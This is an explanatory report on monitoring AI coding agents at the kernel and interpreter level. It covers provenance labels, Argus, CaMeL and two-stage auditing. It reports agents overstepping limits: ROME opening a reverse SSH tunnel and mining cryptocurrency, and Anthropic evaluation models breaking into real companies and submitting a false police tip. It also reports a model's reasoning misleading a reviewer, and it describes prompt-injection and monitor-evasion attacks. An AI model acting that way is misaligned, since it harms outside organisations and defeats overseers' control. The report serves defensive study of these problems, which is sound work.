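The kernel's counters can provide evidence of hidden work that breaks no rule about files or programs, such as cryptocurrency mining. A miner repeats the same calculation for as long as it can, so it keeps a processor or graphics card steadily busy while making few system calls. A coding agent's commands normally use resources in short bursts, with pauses while the model produces text.

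Since a long, useful calculation produces the same steady load, the monitor should compare the load with what the agent is supposed to be doing. If a cgroup keeps a core busy for an hour after the agent's last tool call has returned, it is running something that the harness isn't waiting for. This may be a test server that the agent left running, but it is worth checking. Cgroups don't count computing time on graphics cards, so the monitor needs measurements from the card's driver.

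An attacker can stay below a CPU load threshold by running a cryptocurrency miner slowly. At 20% of one core, a miner uses only 4.8 core-hours a day, but 1,000 containers each running one would use 4,800. Network connections can then be better evidence, because a miner usually has to receive work from other machines and send back results.

### Mining and a tunnel during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes how network alerts at Alibaba exposed behaviour that nobody had been looking for. During the model's reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

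The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations returned at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall alert times with their own records and found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They saw in the model's logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

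In the most serious instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a common protocol for controlling a remote machine. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network makes the connection and the outside machine can then use it to get in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't prevent this. The agent also used graphics processors intended for training to mine cryptocurrency.

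*Let It Flow* reports that the task prompts didn't ask for mining or a tunnel and that the tasks didn't require either. The researchers interpret both as side effects of reinforcement learning. This explanation is plausible, but it is less well supported than the evidence that the agent carried out the actions. The paper doesn't say how mining would have improved the score, how long it lasted or how many episodes it involved, and it doesn't rule out that something in the task files suggested the idea.

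GPU load would probably have been a poor warning sign here, since training keeps GPUs busy anyway. The firewall was outside the agent's intended environment and applied ordinary network traffic rules, so it needed no information about the training task to raise an alarm. But its alerts didn't show which program was responsible. The researchers could attribute the traffic to the agent only because they had also kept accurately timestamped traces of its tool calls.

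### Work that stays under every limit

Hidden work can also happen in the model's replies, where processor counters on the agent's machine show almost nothing. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied malicious tools that do what they advertise but add an unrelated question to their results. The agent's model answers the question as if it were part of the user's task, and the tool passes the answer to its owner. The user still gets a result but pays for the extra tokens.

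The additional work used on average 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary request and lengthened the task by only 3.33%. To test whether this would stand out, Zhang and colleagues ran each ordinary task five times and measured how much its token use varied. The tokens used by one hidden question fell within the range covered by the middle half of those runs. For browser tools, up to eight hidden questions fit within that range. A token limit loose enough for normal variation would therefore also allow the hidden questions.

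They call the attack practically undetectable for existing monitors. This claim is convincing for a single run, but less so for many runs, because random variation averages out. Suppose the cost of a task typically varies by 50% around its mean. The average of 100 runs then varies by only about 5%, so an increase of 18.62% would be clearly visible. An operator could look for such an increase by comparing average costs with and without each tool. In practice, more than 100 runs might be needed, because the malicious tools sometimes changed how the agent approached the task, and the total cost didn't always rise.

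A higher average would not prove that a tool is malicious, since the tool might simply return longer results. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), which studies how attackers misuse resources that agents are allowed to use, argues that what an action means for security depends on who requested the task, who owns the resource and what the work is for. A long calculation on a company's graphics cards creates the same processor load whether the company wanted an agent to run it or a stranger's tool requested it, but the second case is theft.

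## Following data across processes and files

Kernel events show which files a program has read, though not on whose behalf it is working. A monitor can use them to follow data from one program to another and detect thefts that no single event reveals. Suppose an agent's script copies the user's private key into `report.tmp`, a new file in the project folder, and renames the file `report.txt`. An hour later, a sync program that the agent didn't start makes its hourly upload of the folder to the company's shared storage. The script is allowed to write to the project folder and to read the key, because Git needs the key to reach the company's server. The sync program is allowed to upload the folder. None of these events breaks a rule, and the process that sends the key has never opened the key file.

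Schneider's rule against sending after reading would miss this theft if the monitor applied it to each process separately, because one process reads the key and another sends it. The monitor has to connect the two processes through the file. It can do so with provenance labels, which list the sources that may have influenced each process or file. Whenever data may have passed from one process or file to another, the monitor copies the labels as well.

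### Four rules for passing on a label

Agent-Warden, the system by Cui and colleagues, keeps a label in the kernel and passes it on under four rules:

1. A new process inherits its parent's label and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
3. When a process reads a labelled file, the process gets the label.
4. When a labelled process exits, its parent gets the label.

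Failed operations change nothing. All four rules have the same form. If L(u) is the set of labels on u, and an event may pass data from u to v, then

L(v) ← L(v) ∪ L(u)

Each event updates only one process or file, so the monitor doesn't have to search past events. Agent-Warden's single label means "connected with the agent" and starts at the agent's process. To detect a stolen key, a monitor would need another label that starts at the key file. The table shows what each label would newly reach in the example.

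| Event | Agent label | Key label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the script | Script | – | 1 |
| The script reads the key | – | Script | 3 |
| The script writes `report.tmp` | `report.tmp` | `report.tmp` | 2 |
| The script renames it `report.txt` | – | – | – |
| The script exits | – | Agent | 4 |
| The sync program reads `report.txt` | Sync program | Sync program | 3 |

The renamed file keeps its labels because Agent-Warden attaches them to the kernel's record of the file, not to its name. Once the sync program carries the key label, a monitor could block the program's next connection. Agent-Warden only records events and doesn't track network connections, so its record would end at the sync program.

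Cui and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which an unrelated program read a renamed file after the agent had finished. Langfuse, which records what an agent application reports about itself, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, on two kinds of processor. The researchers designed the workload to trigger the four rules, so the test shows that the rules work as intended but does not measure how many false connections they would produce in ordinary work.

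Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% in a stress test that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. The 0.2% figure came from a desktop processor, where the variation between rounds (1.2 percentage points) was larger than the overhead.

Agent-Warden doesn't track sockets, files that a program maps into its memory, or pipes, which pass one program's output directly to another. Not tracking pipes has little effect on the agent label if the agent started both programs, because both inherit the label. But a key label would be lost if one program read the key and piped it to another. File labels also disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of the file.

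The fourth rule is deliberately too broad, since it labels a parent even if the parent never uses its child's results. If the parent has already exited, the label may go to a system process such as systemd, which starts many background services. Under the first rule, every service it started afterwards would carry the agent's label.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system that can block the theft. For each listed file, a person decides whether a task may use it freely, not at all, or only without network access afterwards. The last restriction spreads to every process and file that the data may have reached. ContractWarden checks each send as well as each new connection, because a program may have connected before it read the file. It doesn't need the exit rule because it also tracks pipes, so a parent that reads its child's output through a pipe gets the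 label from the pipe. ContractWarden ignores exit codes, although they can still carry a little information because they have 256 possible values.

### Rules in ActPlane

In ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues presented in June 2026, operators and agents can define their own labels and write rules about them. Two rules might look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "coding-agent"
source KEY = file "**/.ssh/*"

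rule keep-key-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if KEY
  because "This process may hold a private key."

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
  because "Run the tests before committing."
```

Each `source` line defines a label and where it starts. ActPlane compiles the rules into compact tables, which an eBPF program in the kernel checks at each event. `block` prevents an operation. `kill` ends the process just after the operation, which would be too late to stop a message containing the key. A third effect, `notify`, only sends the agent a message.

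The kernel stores the labels of each process or file as a 64-bit mask, a number in which each bit stands for one label. Suppose AGENT is the last bit and KEY the one before it. The agent's script then starts with the mask 01. When it reads the key, the kernel combines the two masks with a bitwise OR, which sets every bit that is set in either of them:

01 OR 10 = 11

The report gets the mask 11 when the script writes it, and the sync program gets the same mask when it reads the report. If the sync program runs in a process tree that ActPlane supervises, the first rule blocks its connection. An OR takes almost no time, but a 64-bit mask can hold only 64 labels.

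The second rule sets the same kind of policy as the state machine for tests and commits. Under its `since` condition, a successful test run stops counting once a process writes to the source folder. A rule can match a program's name and one of its arguments, so here running a single test file counts as much as running the whole suite.

### Why an agent may add rules but not weaken them

An instruction such as "run the full test suite" can't become a rule until someone works out which command runs the tests in that project. The agent has usually read the project already, so Zheng and colleagues let it write such rules. But a hijacked agent could write rules that suit the attacker.

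ActPlane limits this danger by letting agents add restrictions but not remove them. If the inherited rules permit a set of actions P and the agent's own rules permit a set L, the agent can perform only the actions in P ∩ L, which is never larger than P.

The test-first rule forbids commits except after a certain event, and an agent could weaken it by defining something new that counts as that event. A checker in the kernel therefore rejects additions that would satisfy an inherited exception, as well as any change to an inherited rule. An agent's additions apply only to itself and the processes it starts, so they can't obstruct other agents.

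### What projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects to find out which rules are needed. They used language models to help divide the files into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 were policies and the rest descriptions. Reviewers checked the labels on a sample of 100 statements.

| What a monitor needs to check the policy | Share of policies | Example |
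|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the system shows compliance | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one keyword to another |
| One event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The last three groups add up to the 83% of policies that are visible to the system. At most 45% of the policies are within ActPlane's scope, because it doesn't inspect file contents. The 16% that need several events are more important than their share suggests, because 81% of the projects had at least one. They are also the hardest to write as fixed rules, since about 95% of them depended on details of the project or the current task.

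GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies within ActPlane's scope into rules that compiled, for less than three cents each. But some of the rules were too narrow or too broad, which caused many of the errors in later tests.

### Testing ActPlane

For the first test, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of these policies and had an agent produce five recorded runs for each. Two runs complied with the policy, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, through a script, or through a file whose name did not indicate the violation. Another agent then continued each run for up to five steps under one of five monitors, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved if the monitor intervened and the agent then tried to comply or at least identified what was wrong.

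| Monitor | Violations resolved, of 114 | False alarms, of 76 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three monitors of tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as its own version without explanations. That version detected almost as many violations (86 instead of 88), but the agent complied after only 27 of them, compared with 86 when it received a reason. Much of ActPlane's advantage over that version therefore comes from telling the agent what to do next.

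The test favours ActPlane because all the policies were ones it can enforce, and two thirds of the violations took indirect routes that monitors of tool calls handle badly. On direct violations, all the systems performed about equally well. ActPlane also raised false alarms in almost a quarter of the compliant runs, mostly because rules were too broad. Zheng and colleagues later had a model revise the rules for the 28 unresolved violations, and this resolved 26 of them. But the model had seen the evidence from those runs, so this doesn't show how well the new rules would work on other runs.

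The second test used the 361 tasks of OpenAgentSafety. Before each task, GPT-5.5 read the task description and wrote rules that the agent could not change. The only comparison was the same agent without a monitor, which behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these (74%). Its rules also took effect in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

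These tasks are requests for something harmful or lead directly to it, so the description often names the file or command that a rule should protect. A prompt injection on a web page would not be in the description, so the 74% is weak evidence about such attacks. Many of the rules concerned particular paths and commands and probably needed only a single event, so the result is better evidence for enforcement in the kernel than for following data between processes.

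Zheng and colleagues found that, when no rule was being broken, ActPlane made a replayed agent session take 1.9% longer with 32 rules and a Linux kernel build take up to 8.4% longer with 100 rules. As with tracing, the overhead is higher for programs that constantly open files. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, so a search through 50,000 files would take about 0.64 seconds longer.

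Cui and colleagues, who designed the competing system ContractWarden, tested both systems on programs that do almost nothing except open, read and close files. ActPlane made the programs 33% to 61% slower in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% slower on a physical machine. ContractWarden made them 12% to 13% slower in the virtual machine and 36% to 62% slower on the physical one. Cui and colleagues chose an extreme workload, but their results show that the range of 1.9% to 8.4% doesn't apply to every program.

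### When labels reach harmless work

In all these systems, an ordinary program can add labels but not remove them, because the kernel can't determine whether a program still holds what it once read. Labels therefore spread to harmless work. Suppose an agent opens a settings file to look up a server's port, and the file also contains a password. From then on, the agent, every command it starts and every file those commands write carry the password label. If labelled processes aren't allowed to use the network, the agent can't download a package.

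The problem is older than AI agents. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) describes it as dependence explosion, in which each output of a long-running process appears to depend on all its earlier inputs. If a process reads 200 files and then writes 50, the monitor records 10,000 possible dependencies, but only 150 would be real if each output used three inputs.

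An agent is a particularly bad case because it runs for a long time and reads the output of nearly every command. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a monitor that tracks this output through pipes. Once a command has read a secret and returned its output, the agent and all its later commands carry the label for the rest of the session. Argus does this deliberately because the model could copy the secret into any later command. To keep the agent usable, Argus still lets labelled processes contact hosts that follow from the user's request, and a language model judges their other connections.

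In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could slow the spread of sensitive labels. The labels reached fewer tool calls when more agents shared the work, when agents could contact each other directly, and when one agent handled most of the sensitive tools. But if n agents are all directly connected, the operator has to monitor n(n − 1)/2 channels, or 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Even in the best arrangement, some harmless calls still received sensitive labels. The simulation did not use language models, so the size of these effects may differ in practice.

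Someone therefore has to be able to remove labels. In ActPlane, whoever writes a rule can remove them. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh process without the inherited labels. The harness should control this step, because a hijacked agent could otherwise use it to discard its own labels. Cui and colleagues would have a trusted mechanism remove labels. For example, an operator could approve a program that turns customer records into monthly totals, and the monitor could then treat the totals as public. The program has to be correct, because the monitor would also treat any customer's name left in the totals as public.

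Labelling too little is also dangerous. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) notes that a missing event can hide an important flow. If the tracer loses the event in which the script writes the key to the report, neither the report nor the sync program that uploads it gets a label.

### Labels on individual values

Tracking smaller units reduces the unnecessary spread. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) recommended more detailed records as the basic remedy for dependence explosion, but described collecting them with low overhead as an unsolved problem. An interpreter has an advantage in collecting such records because it handles every value in the program it runs.

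CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind, makes use of this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that it divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted content but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan and records for each value where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's policies. A simplified plan might be:

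```
settings = read_file("server.env")
notes = read_file("meeting.txt")
summary = reader_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("ana@example.com", summary)
```

Suppose only the user may read `server.env`, while Ana may read the meeting notes. The summary depends only on the notes, so CaMeL allows the email. If the last line sent `settings` instead, CaMeL would refuse. A kernel monitor receives the same events in both cases (a process reads two files and then connects to a mail server), so it would have to refuse both emails or allow both.

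The kernel monitor has the advantage once the plan starts another program.

| Situation | Kernel labels on processes and files | CaMeL's labels on values |
|---|---|---|
| A plan reads a secret file and a public one, and sends only the public text | Can't distinguish this from sending the secret | Allows the public text |
| A shell command copies a secret file without printing it | Label the copy | Don't cover the copy, because no value in the plan changes |
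| A compiled program sends the copy | Reveal that a labelled process is connecting | Cover only the command and the text it returns |
| A model summarises a secret document and a public one together | Label the process | Label the whole summary |

In the last situation, neither approach can determine how much of the secret remains in the summary. *Sightline* (2026) addresses this by estimating which inputs influenced a model's tool call. With a small model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Such estimates help reduce false alarms, but they are not reliable enough for an operator who must never leak a certain key.

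Labels on values can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL. One fetched job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The first two agents safely handled an instruction hidden in the database as untrusted data. The coordinator then included it in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels on the data. On a benchmark of such attacks, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and none with the two channels. The researchers used no policies about data in these tests, so the results concern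 control over the agents' actions rather than CaMeL's data tracking.

This protection makes agents less capable. On a set of industrial tasks, separate copies of CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model must decide on all possible steps before it sees any tool output. This would probably be especially hard for coding agents, which often choose the next step by reading an error message.

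In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent keep reacting to results but require it to write its programs in a safe subset of Scala. Secret data arrives in a sealed container. The agent's code can transform the contents, but the compiler rejects any transformation that could write a file or use the network. This approach needs no labels at run time, but existing shell scripts and build tools can't offer the same guarantee.

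*Flowsh* (2026) instead tracks data in the shell, where coding agents do most of their work. It follows the data while each command runs and keeps the labels for later commands and sessions. A secret that a command copies from one file to another therefore stays labelled even if its contents never appear in the agent's conversation.

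## Checking actions against the task, and responding to a violation

A monitor needs the user's request to judge some actions, because labels show where a process's data came from but not what the user wanted. Suppose an agent's command deletes `~/docs/report.txt`. The deletion is part of the job if the user asked the agent to clear out old reports, but it is a mistake or an attack if the user asked for a summary of the report. The kernel receives the same system call in both cases, with the same file name and from the same kind of process, so a fixed rule that either forbids or permits the deletion will be wrong in one of them.

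ContractWarden requires a person to decide what each task may do. That is reasonable for a job that runs every night, but hardly for the dozens of small requests a developer types in a day. Argus, the monitor Kashyap and colleagues presented in 2026, instead derives the permissions from the request.

### From the request to a list of rights

Argus must first identify the user's request. An agent's query to its model contains the request along with web pages, file contents and tool results, any of which may include an attacker's instructions. Argus reads the query before encryption, as AgentSight does. It accepts text as the user's request only if the same text also arrived on the command line, at the terminal or through another input channel that the operator has set up. It therefore doesn't treat an instruction from a web page as the user's request, even if the harness puts it in a message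 marked as the user's.

A language model then reads only the accepted text and lists the files and hosts named in it, along with what the agent may do with each. Argus checks this list against the text and removes any file or host that doesn't appear there word for word. It also removes any right to change or delete a file unless the model can quote the words requesting it. For a request to summarise `~/docs/report.txt`, the list contains only that file and the right to read it.

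Users rarely name everything a task needs. An agent fixing a failing test may read hundreds of files and install a package. Argus therefore lets the agent read and change any file in its working folder and delete files it created there. The operator adds trusted hosts, such as a package index, and folders for temporary files.

Most operations proceed immediately. Argus holds back those that could affect something beyond the agent's own processes, mainly sending data over the network, changing files outside the permitted folders and deleting files that existed before the session. It handles them in this order:

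1. An eBPF program on a security hook looks up the operation in a table of rights in the kernel. If the table permits it, it proceeds.
2. Otherwise, the eBPF program pauses the process and interrupts the system call before it has any effect.
3. A program outside the kernel compares the file name with the request. It then follows any links to find the file's true location and compares again. For a connection, it checks whether the address belongs to a permitted host.
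4. If these fixed checks don't permit the operation, a second language model, the auditor, decides. It receives the request, the operation, the chain of processes that led to it and a list of the sensitive files the session has read. Its approval counts only if it gives a confidence of at least 0.7.
5. After an approval, the process resumes and the kernel repeats the system call. After a refusal, or if no answer arrives in time, Argus kills the process and everything it has started.

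In the summary example, the request mentions the report but doesn't authorise deleting it, so the auditor has to decide whether to allow the deletion. It should refuse, because summarising a report doesn't require deleting it.

The agent itself keeps running with its conversation intact and can look for another way to do the task. Kashyap and colleagues say that Argus gives the agent structured feedback, but in their detailed description the agent receives only the exit status of the killed command, which doesn't explain why it was killed. The auditor writes a reason with each verdict, so a harness could pass that reason to the agent.

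Argus ends the session after 10 interventions. A pilot test compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and 10 was the smallest that no harmless session came close to reaching.

### Argus against 126 attacks

To test Argus, Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones in which agents run real shell commands. Each successful attack leaves a specific trace, such as a marker file, which the benchmark checks for without relying on Argus's alerts. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each of four models and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The auditor was always GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than any of the agents.

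| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | False alarms in harmless runs | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

Between 61.1% and 100% of attacks failed with Argus, depending on the model, and the average was 74.1%. Kashyap and colleagues call this a blocking rate, but it includes attacks that the agent's model refused to carry out. Without Argus, an average of 45.5% of attacks failed, so Argus raised the average by 28.6 percentage points.

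The improvement for GPT-5.1 is also somewhat overstated. Judging by the results for each type of attack, the attack success rate with Argus includes 15 attacks on the monitor itself, but the rate without Argus leaves them out. Argus detected all 15. Excluding them from both rates raises the success rate with Argus from 38.9% to 44.1%.

Argus did best when an attack required something conspicuous, such as running the attacker's commands or stealing a credential. At least 73.3% of those attacks failed with every model. It did much worse when the attack resembled ordinary work. When the attacker's instructions were in a local file, a web page or a search result, only 20% to 46.7% of attacks failed with the three models other than Opus 4.7. Fixed checks help little against these attacks because the user's task also involves reading files and requesting web pages, so detection depends mostly on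 the auditor.

In another group of attacks, the user's own request contained the malicious instruction. With GPT-5.1, which rarely refuses, 93.3% of these attacks succeeded despite Argus. This follows from the design, since Argus checks everything else against that request, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude malicious users from the threats it is meant to stop.

They also tried six adaptive attacks, which probe how Argus decides on network connections. Three of the six succeeded against each of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Without Argus, the numbers were three, two and three, so Argus gave these models no measurable protection. Only Opus 4.7 improved, from three successful attacks to none. Six attacks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 74.1% holds against an attacker who has studied the monitor.

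The evidence that killing a single process preserves the agent's work is stronger. Argus raised false alarms in 12 of the 43 harmless runs with GLM-5.2, yet the model's task completion rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points. CaMeL, which restricts the agent's plan in advance, stopped 54.8% of the attacks on GPT-5.1, but the agent completed only 77.0% of its tasks.

Kashyap and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible because Argus takes only 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent. That figure doesn't include the time a held command waits for the auditor. An agent that contacts many hosts the user never named would wait repeatedly for a model's reply.

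### Auditing only selected actions

Having a language model read every action an agent takes can cost nearly as much as running the agent. Two-stage auditing reduces this cost by passing actions through a cheap, fixed filter before the model audits them. Argus works this way. Zhang and colleagues tested another such system on OpenAgentSafety, with model-written rules as the filter.

Some of these rules depend only on the action the agent is about to take, such as its type or certain words in a command. Others also depend on earlier events, and match, for example, a destructive operation that follows a colleague's request. If a rule matches, the auditor receives the task description and the agent's recent actions and messages, and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious before it runs. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

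The system used 14,600 tokens per run with the refined gate, compared with 47,800 when the auditor inspected every action. At 10,000 such runs a day, that would save 332 million tokens a day.

The gate explains only part of the drop in detection from 81.5% to 72.8%. Its rules missed the decisive action in five harmful runs, but in five others the auditor inspected the relevant actions and judged them too mildly. The auditor's instructions also affect detection. Before refinement, the gate sent the auditor 6.64 actions per run, compared with 8.15 in the full audit, but the system detected only 37.0% of harmful runs. The small difference in inspections can hardly explain such a low rate, so the auditor's original, generic instructions were probably the cause.

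The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a request because the recorded run contained harmful material. In one case, the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots was enough to cause a refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the system's 59 detections depended on one. Without refusals, the detection rate would be 55.6%, or possibly higher, because the audit stopped at each refusal and later actions might have led to a detection.

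Treating a refusal as a violation makes sense when the alternative is letting an unchecked action through. But the operator then depends on a filter that somebody else designed for another purpose and can change at any time. An attacker could also plant alarming text in a file to trigger a refusal and stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

The test used recordings of earlier runs, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated multi-agent systems, in which the two-stage audit detected all 20 attacks and used more than 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The 20 harmless runs caused no false alarms, but they didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, which are the hardest to judge.

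### Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

Most of these tests involve attackers or colleagues who push an agent towards harm. In four incidents at Anthropic, nobody had tampered with the task, and the agents caused harm by pursuing it in the wrong place.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills. Anthropic gave the models a fictional scenario and told them to retrieve a secret from a machine in a test network built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

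- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work because of an error in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into another organisation's systems. The run ended when its token budget was used up.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs and obtained credentials and user data.
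- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious Python package that 15 real systems ran. It then used credentials from one of those systems to access a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic discovered the last three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It began to review 141,006 evaluation runs on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and identified them a day later. The earliest of the three dated from April. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third when it published its report. The review missed some runs with internet access, so Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

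Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but usually it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, and a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

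Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts with the same two-stage method. A simple scan first selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the past, but reviewing transcripts can't retrieve data that has already left the network.

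Anthropic therefore built a classifier that works during the run. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false.

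### How Anthropic's monitors would have performed

In its September assessment, Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded runs from the three later incidents. It reports that the new classifier catches such behaviour reliably, but gives no rates. It gives more detail about three monitors with other purposes.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against misuse for hacking, applied to the actions only | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |
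| Claude Code's auto mode, which judges each action before it runs | 66% of actions blocked | 7% | 55% |
| Review after the run by a language model | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% |

The misuse classifiers would have ended every run, because a single flagged turn is enough. But they would also have ended the legitimate exercise, and they flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations. Breaking into a machine is the assigned task inside the test network but a crime outside it, and a monitor that doesn't take the task into account can't distinguish the two.

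Auto mode does take the task into account, and this probably explains its poor result with the internal research model. Its instructions are not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise, and this run looked unusually like a regular exercise. The monitor therefore needs a description of the task's limits as well as the task itself, for example a list of addresses that belong to the exercise.

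The percentages don't directly measure how much harm was prevented, because that depends on what the model does after a block. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Claude Code also prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row. If each action were blocked independently, the chance of any three consecutive actions all being blocked would be 0.66³, or 29%, at the rate for Mythos 5, and 0.07³, or 0.03%, at the rate for the internal model. At those rates, the user would have been prompted quickly in the Mythos 5 run and probably never in the internal model's run.

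With Mythos 5, the post-run review failed for a different reason. The reviewing model also read the agent's reasoning, where Mythos 5 repeatedly said its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewer accepted that explanation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped the reviewer, which would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't described the harm it had caused. An operator could therefore run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This roughly doubles the cost of review and adds some false alarms.

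### The false police tip

A monitor can also fail because the instructions it enforces are incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In some, it worked around restrictions on data or on its own web tool.

In a test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.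 The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

A list of permitted actions could have closed the gap left here by a list of forbidden ones. If the test had allowed the model to read pages and submit forms only on sites built for testing, a proxy could have refused the tip without evaluating its content. Argus might not have helped, because a task about random web pages gives the auditor a reason to approve almost any host. Also, at the kernel level, reading a page and submitting a form both look like an encrypted connection.

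Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour. This prevents a repeat but makes the tests less realistic.

### Choosing a response

Once a monitor detects a violation, the operator wants to prevent as much damage as possible, but also to lose little work if the alarm is false. Suppose an agent has worked on a task for two hours when one of its commands starts sending 10,000 customer records to an outside host, at 100 records per second. Someone who receives an alert needs five minutes to stop the command.

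| Response | Records sent | Work lost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 10,000 | None |
| Alert a person | 10,000 | The person's five minutes |
| Slow the command to one record per second and alert a person | About 300 | A delay of five minutes |
| Block every attempt to send | None | Whatever depended on the transfer |
| Kill the process 50 milliseconds after the first record | About 5 | The command's unsaved results |
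| Hold the first record, then kill the process | None | The command's unsaved results |
| Hold the first record, then end the session | None | Up to two hours of the agent's work |

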